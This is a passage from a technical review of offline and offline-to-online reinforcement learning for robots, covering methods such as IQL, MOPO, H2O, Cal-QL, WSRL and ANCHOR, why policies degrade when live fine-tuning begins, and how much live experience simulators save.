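where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With τ above 0.5, the loss penalises V more for being too low than for being too high. Statisticians call the result an *expectile*. If a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 0 and 10, the minimum is at V = 10τ. Thus τ = 0.5 gives the average, 5, while τ = 0.7 gives 7 and τ = 0.9 gives 9.

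The critic then learns from the target r + γV(s′), which contains no next action a′ and so doesn't require estimating the value of an untried action. It uses the ordinary squared error, which averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes. A poor grasp sometimes holds by chance, and a loss that favoured high outcomes would lead the critic to overrate it.

Finally, the policy learns to imitate the log, weighting each recorded action by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). Setting β = 0 gives plain imitation. In the example above, β = 0.1 gives the better action 2.7 times the weight of the worse one. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes an alternative in which the policy follows the critic's estimates directly and a penalty keeps it close to the recorded actions.

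Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. In practice, a very high τ brings back a milder form of the original problem, because an action in a small sample may look best only because of noise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a compromise between these two effects.

IQL does well at stitching. In one benchmark, a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a large maze by joining parts of recorded routes. IQL reached the goal in about 40 per cent of attempts and CQL in 16 per cent, according to results compiled in *Uni-O4* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2024). A simpler method that learned the value of the operator's behaviour and improved on it only once never reached the goal. IQL is still a common building block, used in two of the newer methods below. But it can't discover a good action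 that is missing from the log, which is the main reason to add a model or a simulator.

### Practising inside a learned model

A *learned model* is a network trained on the logs to predict the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. The policy can practise in it as it would in a simulator, including with actions that the operator never took. The danger is that training steers the policy towards situations where the model's errors make it look better than it is, as happened to Jakobi and colleagues with their noiseless simulator.

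Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Yu and colleagues' analysis allows λ = γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99. If the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability, the penalty is then 0.99 per step, the same loss that the simulation lemma assumes. With this penalty, a policy's return in the model can't exceed its return on the real system, so a policy that scores well in the model also performs well in reality.

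With this λ, a 1 per cent error would cancel nearly all of a reward of 1, which is far too strict for practical use. The true error is also unknown, so Yu and colleagues estimate it from the uncertainty of the model's own networks. This estimate is a heuristic, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. A related method, MOReL, ends the practice run as soon as the uncertainty passes a threshold. MOPO deducts from the reward instead, so the policy can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

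*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) adapts MOPO to the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Its model has a shared core and five output networks, and u is the disagreement among their five predictions. The predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere. When the model predicted many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, the disagreement rose with the actual error.

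The size of the penalty mattered. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards inside the model, but outside it the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or above, the policy was too cautious. A value in between worked, and the researchers also ran policies trained this way on the real robot. They believe this was the first time a legged robot had walked with a policy trained only in a model learned from logs. However, the penalty experiment used logs from an expert policy that already walked well, so it doesn't show that the method could produce a good walking policy from poor data.

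### Combining logs with an imperfect simulator

The H2O method of Niu and colleagues trains one critic on both logged data, which reflects the true dynamics, and simulated data, which has wider coverage. It corrects for the simulator's errors in two ways and has no live stage.

First, it gives each simulated transition the weight

P_real(s′ | s, a) / P_sim(s′ | s, a)

in the critic's squared error. A simulated outcome that rarely happens in reality then hardly counts. Since nobody knows these probabilities, Niu and colleagues train two classifiers to distinguish logged samples from simulated ones. One classifier sees the whole transition and gives the probability p that it is real. The other sees only the state and action and gives the probability q. By Bayes' rule, the weight is

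[p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

If p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the transition counts a quarter as much as a logged one. Dividing by the odds for q is necessary because a transition may look simulated only because the operator never took that action, even if the simulator predicted its result correctly.

The second correction is a penalty like CQL's. It lowers the critic's estimates for simulated states and actions, most strongly where the classifiers indicate a large difference in dynamics, and raises the estimates for logged ones.

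Niu and colleagues tested the parts separately on a running robot called HalfCheetah. The ordinary simulation stood in for reality, and a copy with doubled gravity served as the imperfect simulator. The average returns in the stand-in for reality were:

| Training method | Return |
|---|---|
| Simulator only | 4,513 |
| Logs only (CQL) | 5,774 |
| H2O without the weights | 4,721 |
| H2O with the same penalty everywhere | 6,675 |
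| H2O | 6,813 |

Without the weights, training on the simulator and the logs together produced a worse policy than training on the logs alone. Targeting the penalty made little difference, since its gain of 138 was smaller than the variation between training runs.

H2O has two notable successors. In *H2O+*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2023) keep the weights but drop the penalty, which they consider too pessimistic. They learn V(s) from the logs, as in IQL, and mix it into the target at 10 per cent, with the usual critic estimate making up the other 90 per cent. The real data thus pull the estimates gently towards plausible values, and the policy can still explore in the simulator.

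*State Revisit and Re-explore* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SR2, a method that can start a simulated attempt from a state recorded in the real log. An attempt that starts from the beginning accumulates simulator errors before it reaches the interesting states. With the 1 per cent error per step from the earlier example, starting from a recorded state at step 80 raises the guaranteed overlap with reality at step 100 from 37 to 82 per cent.

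SR2 sorts the logged states by reward and draws one at random, and a second policy then decides whether to restart there. The second policy's reward comes from changes in the critic's estimates. Restarting seems to matter more than how the states are selected. In one HalfCheetah task, H2O scored 5,928, H2O with random restarts 7,098 and full SR2 7,315. The method needs a simulator that can start from any recorded state, which is easy for a rigid robot but may be hard for a system with many unmeasured variables.

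All three studies also tested their policies on a real robot that balances on two wheeled legs and has to stand still. Each trained H2O for its own robot:

| Study | Robot and recorded data | H2O | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues (H2O) | 100,000 steps under human control | Stood steadily after 11 seconds | CQL crashed at 12 seconds |
| Niu and colleagues (H2O+) | 12 kg, on carpet; 16,588 steps | Fell within 3 seconds | H2O+ and IQL stood for over 30 seconds |
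| Chen and colleagues (SR2) | 8 kg; 1 million steps | Lost its balance after about 15 seconds | SR2 stood throughout |

In each comparison, the newest method performed best, but its own inventors ran it. The papers present the results as curves over time rather than success rates over many attempts. H2O's varying results suggest that its performance depends heavily on the robot, the data and the tuning.

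The carpet test is the most informative because its log covers only about 90 seconds of operation. IQL learned to balance from this log alone, while H2O also used a simulator but fell. However, IQL let the robot swing by as much as 1.6 metres, while H2O+, which also used a simulator, kept it within 0.2 metres. When the task was to roll forward at 0.2 metres per second, IQL rolled backwards and only H2O+ followed the target. An imperfect simulator can therefore add a lot to a short log if the method handles the simulator's errors well.

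### A few demonstrations instead of a log

Sometimes the only real data are a few demonstrations without rewards. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation*, start with demonstrations in a simulator and train the policy there for a million steps. At the same time they train a *world model*, which compresses each state into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change.

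The method constructs a reward for this practice using two sets of networks. One set estimates how typical a state and action are of the expert's demonstrations, and the other estimates how typical they are of the policy's own behaviour so far. The reward is high for behaviour that resembles the expert's but that the policy hasn't practised much. This encourages the policy to visit many more states than the demonstrations cover.

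The researchers then collected 15 or 30 real demonstrations per task and used them to adjust the policy and the part of the network that compresses the state. This step is supervised learning, with no trial and error on the real robot, so the method has no live stage.

On four tasks with real robot arms, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts. It pushed a cube to its target in all 10 attempts but stacked one cube on another in only 5 of 10. The best alternative, an imitation method called SQIL that also includes practice in the simulator, succeeded in 15 of 40. Plain imitation of the real demonstrations succeeded in 13, and plain imitation of simulated demonstrations followed by real ones succeeded in 9. This suggests that the practice in simulation helped, rather than the simulated demonstrations themselves.

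However, the comparison may favour the new method. The researchers collected the real demonstrations by running their own pretrained policy on the robot while a person corrected it. The data therefore concentrate on the situations that this policy gets into, which is ideal for correcting it but less so for the other methods.

### From simulator to logs to live learning

Uni-O4, the method of Lei and colleagues, adds a live stage. It trains the policy in a simulator, then on logs from the real robot, and finally live on that robot. All three stages use the same algorithm, PPO.

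Because PPO is on-policy, it can't normally learn from logs. For the middle step, Lei and colleagues therefore train Q(s, a) and V(s) on the logs, as in IQL, and use Q − V to estimate how much better an action is than usual. PPO's limit on the size of each update keeps the policy close to a reference policy, which is initially the one from the simulator. From time to time, the method compares the two policies in a learned model, and the updated policy becomes the new reference only if it scores better. On benchmark tasks, this comparison agreed with the true ranking about 80 per cent of the time.

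The researchers tested the whole chain on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, which had to run across a latex mattress. They did not simulate the mattress, which is hard to model. They trained the first policy for about ten minutes on flat simulated ground, without domain randomisation. With this policy, the robot's feet sank into the mattress and it tipped over after a few metres.

The log contained 180,000 steps of such attempts, or an hour of data at 50 steps per second. After offline training on this log, the robot crossed the mattress at about 0.8 metres per second, but it crashed when commanded to go faster. Another 100,000 steps of live learning, about 33 minutes, raised its speed to 1.6 metres per second. A version trained with IQL on the logs and then live for the same number of steps did worse at both speeds. Walk These Ways, a publicly available policy trained on about two billion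 steps of heavily randomised simulation, also did worse at both.

Collecting the log for the offline step meant running a failing policy on the robot for an hour on the mattress, although Lei and colleagues present this step as the safe part of the chain. Only the training happens away from the robot. This is acceptable for a small robot on a soft surface, but it would be much riskier for a 100-kilogram humanoid. It is also unclear how much of the real data the task required, because Lei and colleagues didn't test the Go1 with the kind of random-torque training that kept TOCABI upright on a gym mat.

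## Why can a trained policy get worse when live learning begins, and what prevents it?

Live learning made the Go1 faster on its mattress, but it can ruin a policy that already works. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024), Zhou, Peng and colleagues used logs to train policies for a robot arm that had to complete four tasks in a kitchen, then continued training live without the logs. The success rate of the policies trained with CQL and IQL fell almost to zero and never recovered. They call this *forgetting*, and they use *unlearning* for a drop from which the policy may recover. The kitchen was simulated, as are most of the "live" systems in this line of research, so that researchers can repeat an experiment many times.

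Unlearning may not last long. In 24 simulated runs in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the median policy took 12,000 steps to return to its starting level, and all had returned within 38,000. At ten steps a second, that is 20 minutes and a little over an hour. The paper suggests keeping the starting policy as a fallback until the new one recovers. The same problem occurs on real robots. In *Simulation Distillation* (2026), the performance of simulator-trained policies often collapsed when standard methods continued their training on the hardware.

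### The downward spiral

Suppose that an arm can grasp a cube in three ways, and that the critic has learned their values accurately in a simulator that is wrong about contact:

| Grasp | Value in the simulator | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 80 | 30 |
| Sideways | 60 | 10 |
| Slow | 50 | 50 |

The starting policy uses the quick grasp. On the real arm the cube slips, so the critic's estimate for this grasp should drop from 80 to 30 as it trains on the new data. The estimate drops slowly because each update moves it only part of the way, and the target of each update includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, which may be just as outdated.

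Meanwhile, the actor keeps favoring the grasp with the critic's highest estimate. Once the estimate for the quick grasp drops below 60, the actor switches to the sideways grasp, whose estimate still comes from simulation, and the arm does worse than before.

When the sideways grasp fails, the critic lowers its estimate for that grasp too, which by itself would leave the actor with the slow grasp. But the failed grasp also knocks the cube into positions that neither the simulated nor the earlier live data contain. The critic's estimates there are guesses, and the actor again chooses the actions that the critic overestimates most, which produces even less familiar data. Because one network produces all the estimates, correcting some of them also disturbs others that were right. This is the *downward spiral*, which occurs when the policy changes faster than the critic can correct its errors.

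In a simulated race car whose dynamics differed mildly from those it had trained on, As and colleagues found that performance fell with the ordinary Soft Actor-Critic algorithm. In a large share of the states the car visited, the critic predicted a much higher return than the car went on to earn. With a stabilised version of the algorithm, most of the critic's predictions were only slightly too high.

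They explain the danger with a result by Kakade and Langford. Over a series of policy updates, the guaranteed improvement is a discounted sum, over all steps, of

advantage − 2 × |critic error|

where the *advantage* is how much better the new policy's action is than the old policy's usual behaviour. If the new actions are better by 0.5 per step, the guarantee requires an average critic error below 0.25. Beyond that, the new policy may still be better, but it may also be worse than the one from the simulator.

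### Slowing down the actor

As and colleagues did more than 100 training runs on real robots to find out which precautions help. They used the Franka arm, the race car and a Unitree Go1 that followed speed commands. They ran each condition three times with different random seeds, and a person reset the robot after every attempt. An attempt lasted up to 250 steps for the arm and the car and 1,000 for the Go1. The networks learned between attempts, with 1,250 critic updates each time.

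How well the starting policy transferred to the real robot depended on how many simulators it trained in. The Go1 policy that needed no live learning had trained in 8,192 randomised simulators at once. One that trained in only 128 did about equally well in simulation but transferred poorly. Off-policy algorithms need some care with thousands of simulators, because popular versions of Soft Actor-Critic make one update each time all the simulators advance by a step, so the networks get very few updates for the amount of data.

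During live learning, the most important precaution was to update the actor less often. The stable version updated the actor once per 20 critic updates and lowered its learning rate, which sets the size of each change, to 0.00001. The comparison version updated the actor with every critic update and used the same learning rate for the actor and the critic. Only the stable version improved the policy, and it did so on all three robots.

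This comparison changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The team also tested delays of 1, 5, 10 and 20 critic updates in simulation. They created an artificial reality gap by replacing the cube with a soft ball, making the floor more slippery or giving the car more realistic tyres. Longer delays combined with a lower learning rate made training much more stable for every robot. The results were similar with TD3, another off-policy algorithm. TD3 normally updates the actor after every second critic update, and performance could still drop sharply with delays that short.

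As and colleagues also derive a bound that explains the effect. For the current policy and the current mix of data, there is a set of estimates on which the critic would settle if nothing else changed. Call its distance from those estimates the critic error. Suppose that each critic update reduces this error to a fraction q of what it was. After M updates, q^M of it is left. The actor then takes its direction from the critic, and the *sensitivity* measures how far a given critic error can turn that direction. The learning rate scales the whole step. Multiplying these together gives

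error of one actor update ≤ learning rate × sensitivity × q^M × critic error

Nobody knows what fraction q of the critic's error remains after each update on a real robot. If q were 0.9, one critic update before each actor update would leave 90 per cent of the error, and 20 would leave 12 per cent. If the critic learned much more slowly, with q = 0.99, 20 updates would still leave 82 per cent.

Lowering the learning rate from 0.0003, the highest value in the simulated tests, to 0.00001 reduces the bound by a further factor of 30. It also shrinks the useful part of each step by the same factor. The lower rate helps because the policy changes little between attempts, so the new data stay close to the data the critic was trained on. However, the bound covers only the critic's distance from the estimates it would converge to, and those estimates can be wrong for actions missing from the data.

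### Two ways to fill the buffer

The critic's errors also depend on the data in the replay buffer. Replacing all the simulated transitions with live ones at once abruptly changes the estimates the critic should settle on. To soften the change, As and colleagues draw a share α of each training batch from live data and the rest from older data, gradually raising α from 0.5 to 1.

In one version, the older data were the simulator transitions used to train the starting policy. Raising α to 1 over only five attempts made live learning faster and more stable than using no simulated data and filling the buffer beforehand with the starting policy's attempts. The starting value of α was not critical, since 0.1 and 0.9 both worked on the Franka arm and the race car, though using more live data early improved performance and reduced stability.

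The researchers also repeated the live stage four times on each robot, each time adding the recordings from earlier rounds to the older data. The robots learned faster as the recordings accumulated. Because these data were real, the experiment mainly shows that more real experience helps, and is weaker evidence about how to handle the change from simulation to reality.

If the older data are not available, a *warm start* can replace them. The starting policy acts on the live system without learning, and its transitions fill the buffer. As and colleagues collected 5,000 transitions this way for the Franka arm and the Go1, and 1,250 for the car, which is about 21 seconds of driving at 60 actions a second. Without a warm start, performance dropped noticeably on the Go1 and the car, but the arm learned just as well. A warm start was not enough by itself, because the version with frequent actor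 updates had failed on all three robots despite having one.

With only three runs per condition, small differences between these settings mean little. But frequent actor updates failed on three very different machines, which is much harder to explain by chance.

### When a good action has a low score

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, found a different cause of unlearning in policies trained with CQL, which is designed to underestimate values to keep the policy close to the logs. The critic's estimates were far below the true values at the end of the offline stage and jumped when live learning began. Performance fell at the same time and recovered as the estimates reached the right range.

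Suppose the policy has learned a good action worth 10, which the critic pessimistically values at 2. During live learning, the policy tries a worse action worth 5, and the critic learns this value correctly. The worse action now has the higher estimate, so the policy switches to it. The policy returns to the good action only after the critic corrects its estimate for that action too.

The remedy is to prevent the estimates from becoming too low in the first place. Cal-QL uses a *reference policy*, normally the operator whose behaviour the logs record. Its value V_ref(s) is easy to estimate, because the logs show how much reward the operator went on to collect from each state. The estimates are *calibrated* if the critic's average value for the learned policy's actions is at least V_ref(s) in every logged state. To achieve this, Nakamoto and colleagues change one term in CQL's penalty:

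α · (E_policy[max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s))] − E_data[Q(s, a)])

In this formula, α is the strength of the penalty, as in CQL, not the share of live data. The penalty still pushes Q(s, a) down where it is above V_ref(s). Where Q(s, a) is below V_ref(s), the maximum does not depend on Q, so the penalty stops pushing it down.

If the operator earned 7 from this state on average, the good action's estimated value stays at about 7 or more, so the actor doesn't choose the bad action, which is valued at 5. If the operator earned only 4, the good action's estimate could fall to 4, and the actor would then choose the bad action. So calibration protects only against actions worse than the reference policy.

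Nakamoto and colleagues tested this on eleven simulated tasks, scored from 0 to 100. These included the kitchen, a four-legged robot in a maze and a five-fingered hand. The average scores before and after live learning were:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 |
| CQL, then live learning without the penalty | 42 | 29 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |

The starting policies of CQL and Cal-QL were about equally good, so Cal-QL's advantage arose during live learning. The difference was greatest when the hand had to turn a pen, where CQL fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. The third row shows that switching off the pessimism when live learning begins isn't enough, because the estimates are still too low.

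Calibration matters most when the logs cover a narrow range of behavior. In a maze with varied logs, CQL's estimates were already on a reasonable scale, and it did about as well as Cal-QL. When the logs came from a scripted controller that always went from one fixed place to another, CQL's performance dropped and did not recover, while Cal-QL's did not drop.

Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the decline to values that are too low, while As and colleagues found values that were too high. The errors differ because of the offline stage. As and colleagues used an ordinary algorithm in a simulator where the manoeuvre works, so their critic learned its values from those successes, whereas CQL lowers its estimates on purpose. Either error would be harmless if it were the same for every action, because adding a constant to all the estimates leaves the best action unchanged. The policy gets worse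 when live data correct some of the estimates and not others.

### Half old data, or none

Cal-QL continues to train on the logs during live learning, mixing them with the new data. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked whether the logs make the offline stage unnecessary. Their method, RLPD, starts with random networks and learns live from the beginning, taking half of each training batch from the logs and half from new experience. It therefore has only one stage, but other papers in this field use it as a baseline.

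Drawing a fixed half of each batch from live data matters if the log is large. If an engineer instead loads a million old transitions into the buffer, only about 1 per cent of each batch is new after 10,000 live steps. Ball and colleagues found that loading a large log of mediocre behaviour this way helped at first but limited later improvement. The exact split between old and new data mattered less, although training only on old data failed.

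RLPD also needs protection against runaway estimates, so it uses *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the critic to keep their overall size within a fixed limit. This caps the value the critic can assign to any action, however unfamiliar, at a maximum that depends on the weights of its last layer. On three tasks with the five-fingered hand and only 22 human demonstrations in total, RLPD beat earlier methods when it used layer normalisation and made no progress without it.

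On 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods, many of which had an offline stage. This weakens the case for two-stage learning, because it suggests that the logs are more useful as training data than as the source of a starting policy. But the comparison does not measure the damage that early mistakes can do. A policy with random weights moves erratically, which is harmless in a simulated maze but may break a real robot arm.

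*Warm-start reinforcement learning* (WSRL), from Zhou and colleagues, trains an actor and a critic on the logs, usually with Cal-QL, and then discards the logs. The resulting policy collects 5,000 live transitions without being updated. Training then continues with ordinary Soft Actor-Critic, without pessimism but with ten critics instead of the usual two and four critic updates for every actor update.

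One experiment on the kitchen task tested what the logs contribute by varying their share of each batch from 25 per cent down to 0. The less logged data each batch contained, the worse the critic's predictions became on the logged situations, while its predictions on the new data stayed accurate. A critic can therefore predict well on recent data while losing what it learned offline.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to low value estimates that spread from later states to earlier ones. Suppose a state is worth 10 and the critic's estimate is correct. In the next state, a slightly changed policy now takes an unfamiliar action that is also worth 10 but that the pessimistic critic values at 2. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the first state becomes 0.99 × 2, or about 2, so the critic lowers its correct estimate. That low estimate then enters the target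 for the state before it. They also call this a downward spiral, although here the estimates themselves go down.

The warm-up data counteract this because the starting policy's actions resemble those in the logs, where the estimates are less pessimistic. Further experiments support this explanation:

- Filling the buffer with random actions was hardly better than leaving it empty, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more data.
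- Live data from the starting policy worked better than the same number of transitions from the logs.
- A warm-up of 1,000 steps was sometimes too short. One of 20,000 steps slowed later learning in the kitchen.

WSRL's performance still dips after the warm-up, but it recovers faster than CQL and Cal-QL when those methods don't keep the logs. Freezing the policy for 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic learns only postpones the dip until the policy starts to change. On simulated tasks, WSRL usually learned faster than RLPD and finished with better performance than Cal-QL, even when RLPD and Cal-QL kept the logs.

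Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real Franka arm that had to fit a plastic block with pegs into a frame. After training with Cal-QL on a log of about 17,000 transitions of mixed quality, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. It then collected warm-up data for 11 minutes and learned for 7, after which it succeeded in all 20. SERL, a version of RLPD for real robots, had the same log but no offline stage, and after 50 minutes it failed in all 20 attempts. This is good evidence for starting with a trained policy, but little evidence on whether to keep using the log during live learning, because no one tested a policy that had both the offline stage and the old data.

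### When old data help

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that both sides are right, but about different cases. WSRL clearly beat RLPD in one of the large mazes, but RLPD won by a wide margin when the five-fingered hand had to move a ball. In Nakamoto and colleagues' tests, the starting policy for the ball task scored only 3 out of 100, so the log, which contained 25 human demonstrations, was much more worth preserving than the policy.

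Li and colleagues therefore compare the starting policy's average return with the average return in the log. If the policy is clearly better, they recommend protecting the policy, for instance with a warm-up. If the log is clearly better, they recommend keeping the log in the training batches. They tested this rule in 63 combinations of task, log and offline method, with ten runs each:

| Better source | Cases | Protecting the policy won | No clear difference | Keeping the log won |
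|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Log | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 cases and wrong in 3. It takes little extra work to apply, since a warm-up already provides the starting policy's return. In 13 of the 23 cases where the log was better, it worked better to discard the trained networks as well and start again from random weights with the old data.

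The rule identifies which source to protect, but a warm-up may not protect the policy well enough. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) again removed the logs at the start of live learning and saw sharp early drops in most tasks. Warm-ups of various lengths did not reliably prevent the drops, and neither did Cal-QL, different learning rates or more critic updates per step. These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who accept a dip if the policy recovers quickly, because Cho and colleagues count a deep dip as a failure even if the policy recovers. The depth of the dip is the more relevant measure for a machine that can hurt someone.

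They also tried to stabilise the critic directly by penalising it for moving away from its offline estimates. The critic changed more slowly, but performance still collapsed. Together with the freezing experiment, this suggests that giving the critic more time is not enough if the actor can then change without limit.

Their own method, ANCHOR, ties the actor to the starting policy. The actor maximises

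E[Q(s, a)] − β · KL(current policy ‖ starting policy)

where KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The weight β falls steadily to zero over a set number of live steps. For a given β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting policy's probability for each action by exp(Q(s, a)/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the example with the pessimistic critic, the critic estimates the good action at 2 and the bad one at 5. Suppose the starting policy picks the good action 95 per cent of the time. With β = 10, the new policy picks it 93 per cent of the time. With β = 1, this falls to 49 per cent, and with β = 0.5 to under 5 per cent. A large β thus keeps the policy behaving sensibly while the critic's estimates are corrected.

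On six simulated tasks, ANCHOR greatly reduced the early drop and had the best average success rate at the end. Keeping β constant worked less well than lowering it, because a constant β kept the policy too close to its starting point. The method helps most when the starting policy is already good, since a policy held close to a poor one also performs poorly.

### Simulated data are not a log

In all the benchmark experiments on keeping old data, the logs came from the same system in which the policy continued learning, so the old transitions remained accurate and could at most slow learning down. Some transitions from a simulator, however, show results that never happen in reality.

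In the example with the three grasps, the quick grasp is worth 80 in the simulator and 30 on the real arm. If half of the training data for this grasp come from each source, the critic minimises its squared error at 55. That is more than the 50 for the slow grasp, so the actor prefers the quick one however long it practises. This is why As and colleagues reduce the share of simulated data to zero, while RLPD can keep half of its batch from the logs indefinitely. (The weights in H2O address the same problem by reducing the influence of unrealistic transitions.)

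The methods now compare as follows:

| Source | Start of live learning | Old data in each batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues (RLPD) | Random networks | Half, from logs |
| Nakamoto and colleagues (Cal-QL) | Networks trained on logs | A share, from logs |
| Zhou and colleagues (WSRL) | Networks trained on logs | None, after a warm-up |
| Cho and colleagues (ANCHOR) | Networks trained on logs | None, but the actor stays near the starting policy at first |
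| As and colleagues | Networks trained in simulation | Half at first, falling to none |

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) lists storage, privacy, licensing and restrictions at the place of use as the usual reasons for discarding old data. Several of these may apply to patient records or customers' journeys, but they hardly apply to simulated transitions, which an engineer can usually generate again at any time. It therefore makes sense to keep the old data for a simulator-trained policy's first few attempts and then phase them out.

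### Is the old critic worth keeping?

Most of these precautions are meant to repair the critic from the offline stage. An alternative is to start live learning with a new critic. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options on six simulated robot-arm tasks, starting both from the same policy, which had learned by imitation. A critic trained on the old data gave little or no advantage over one with random weights, and on several tasks it slowed learning.

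One explanation for the decline is that the old critic predicts the return of the starting policy, whereas live learning needs the values of the improved policy. This mismatch remained even when the starting policy succeeded almost every time, and training the critic offline to look for better actions didn't remove it.

This is encouraging for engineers who train with PPO in simulation and have no suitable critic to pass on. But Dong and colleagues used an algorithm that limits the harm a bad critic can do. A small additional network can adjust the starting policy's actions only within fixed limits, so the arm can't suddenly act very differently. They also kept the old data in the buffer. If a random critic could change the actor's behavior without limit, the result could be much worse.

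How much the old critic helps also depends on the data it was trained on. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it sped up learning in the mazes, where the logs covered many different routes, but added little in some tasks with narrower logs. Dong and colleagues trained their critic on expert demonstrations, which contain few alternatives for it to compare. They got better results by training several policies on the same demonstrations and letting each of them act in the environment before live learning began. This is essentially a more varied warm-up, and it improved performance by 26 per cent on average compared with using the old critic.

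*Simulation Distillation* transfers a world model from the simulator and improves it on the real robot by supervised learning. The robot can use the model to predict the outcomes of actions it did not take. On the real robots, this method improved steadily while the standard methods collapsed. An alternative that transferred the simulator's value estimates also avoided the collapse, but it needed far more live experience.

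## How much live experience does the first stage save?

As and colleagues needed ten minutes on the Franka arm, but to work out how much live experience the simulator saved, we also need to know how long the arm would have taken without it. Researchers usually fix a level of performance, such as success in 90 per cent of attempts, and count the live experience each method needs to reach it. They compare the two-stage method either with learning from scratch on the real system or with training on real demonstrations alone.

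Which method saves more live experience can depend on whether attempts or failures are counted. Suppose one method reaches the target after 500 attempts and 250 failures, and another after 600 attempts and 60 failures. The first is faster, but the second is better if failures damage the machine. Most studies report attempts or minutes, which give little information about damage. It can also be hard to tell when a method has reached the target if results are noisy, as in video streaming.

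### Half a million grasps

The best-known figure comes from *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (James, Wohlhart and colleagues, 2018), in which several Kuka robot arms had to pick unfamiliar objects out of a tray, guided by a camera. An earlier system had learned this task from 580,000 real grasps with QT-Opt, an off-policy algorithm. *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* used the same algorithm but first trained its policy in a simulator with plain, uniform colours. A second network, trained only on simulated images, redrew each camera image in that style before the policy received it. During the live stage, the policy also received the original image, and it trained on real and freshly simulated grasps together.

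| Offline stage | Success before live learning | After 5,000 live grasps | After 28,000 live grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580,000 real grasps | 87% | 85% | 96% |
| Plain simulator | 21% | 30% | – |
| Heavily randomised simulator | 33% | 85% | 92% |
| Simulator with redrawn images | 70% | 91% | 94% |

After 5,000 live grasps, about a day's work, the policy first trained in simulation did better than one trained on 580,000 live grasps without a simulator. James and colleagues describe this as a reduction of over 99 per cent. The true saving is probably smaller, because nobody tested how few live grasps would have been enough without a simulator. The 580,000 grasps came from earlier policies, and adding only 28,000 from the current policy raised success from 87 to 96 per cent, so many of the older grasps may have been unnecessary. The best simulator-trained policy fell two points short of that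 96 per cent, but this is a small gap given that each robot made only 102 test grasps.

The table also shows that a policy's success before live learning is a poor predictor of how fast it will improve. Policies from the plain and heavily randomised simulators differed by only 12 points before live learning, but by 55 points after 5,000 live grasps. Most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 grasps. James and colleagues suggest that randomisation forces the network to learn general visual features, which adapt easily to real images.

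Among other things, the live stage restored the policy's tendency to retry grasps. Small artefacts in the redrawn images had made it hard to tell whether the closed gripper held anything, so the policy rarely reopened it for a second attempt. After 5,000 real grasps, the policy was making second attempts again.

### A starting policy that keeps proposing actions

Later methods use the simulator for more than initial weights. *SimLauncher* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a camera-based policy in a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of one particular workspace. The live stage starts with a new actor and a new critic, but the simulator-trained policy continues to propose actions. At each step, the robot chooses between this policy's action and the new actor's, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the action's value. In one task β started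 at 50. At that setting, if the critic's estimates are 0.60 for the old policy's action and 0.55 for the new actor's, the robot takes the old policy's action 92 per cent of the time. As β grows, the robot chooses the action with the higher estimate more often.

Half of each batch used to train the critic comes from live practice, a quarter from successful simulated attempts, and a quarter from successful real attempts. The successful real attempts initially come from the simulator-trained policy. Without them, the critic learned what success looks like mainly from simulated images and undervalued real situations, and the method did much worse.

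Wu and colleagues compared this with two methods that start from 20 human demonstrations. One was RLPD. The other, IBRL, also has an imitation policy that proposes actions. The table gives the success rates at the moment when SimLauncher first reached 100 per cent:

| Task | Live training time | SimLauncher | IBRL | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a banana on a scale | 37.5 min | 100% | 58% | 20% |
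| Inserting toast into a toaster | 41.8 min | 100% | 53% | 47% |
| Lifting a can with a robot hand | 20.0 min | 100% | 82% | 65% |

These averages over three training runs show that SimLauncher was faster, but measuring by what factor would require training the other methods until they also reached 100 per cent.

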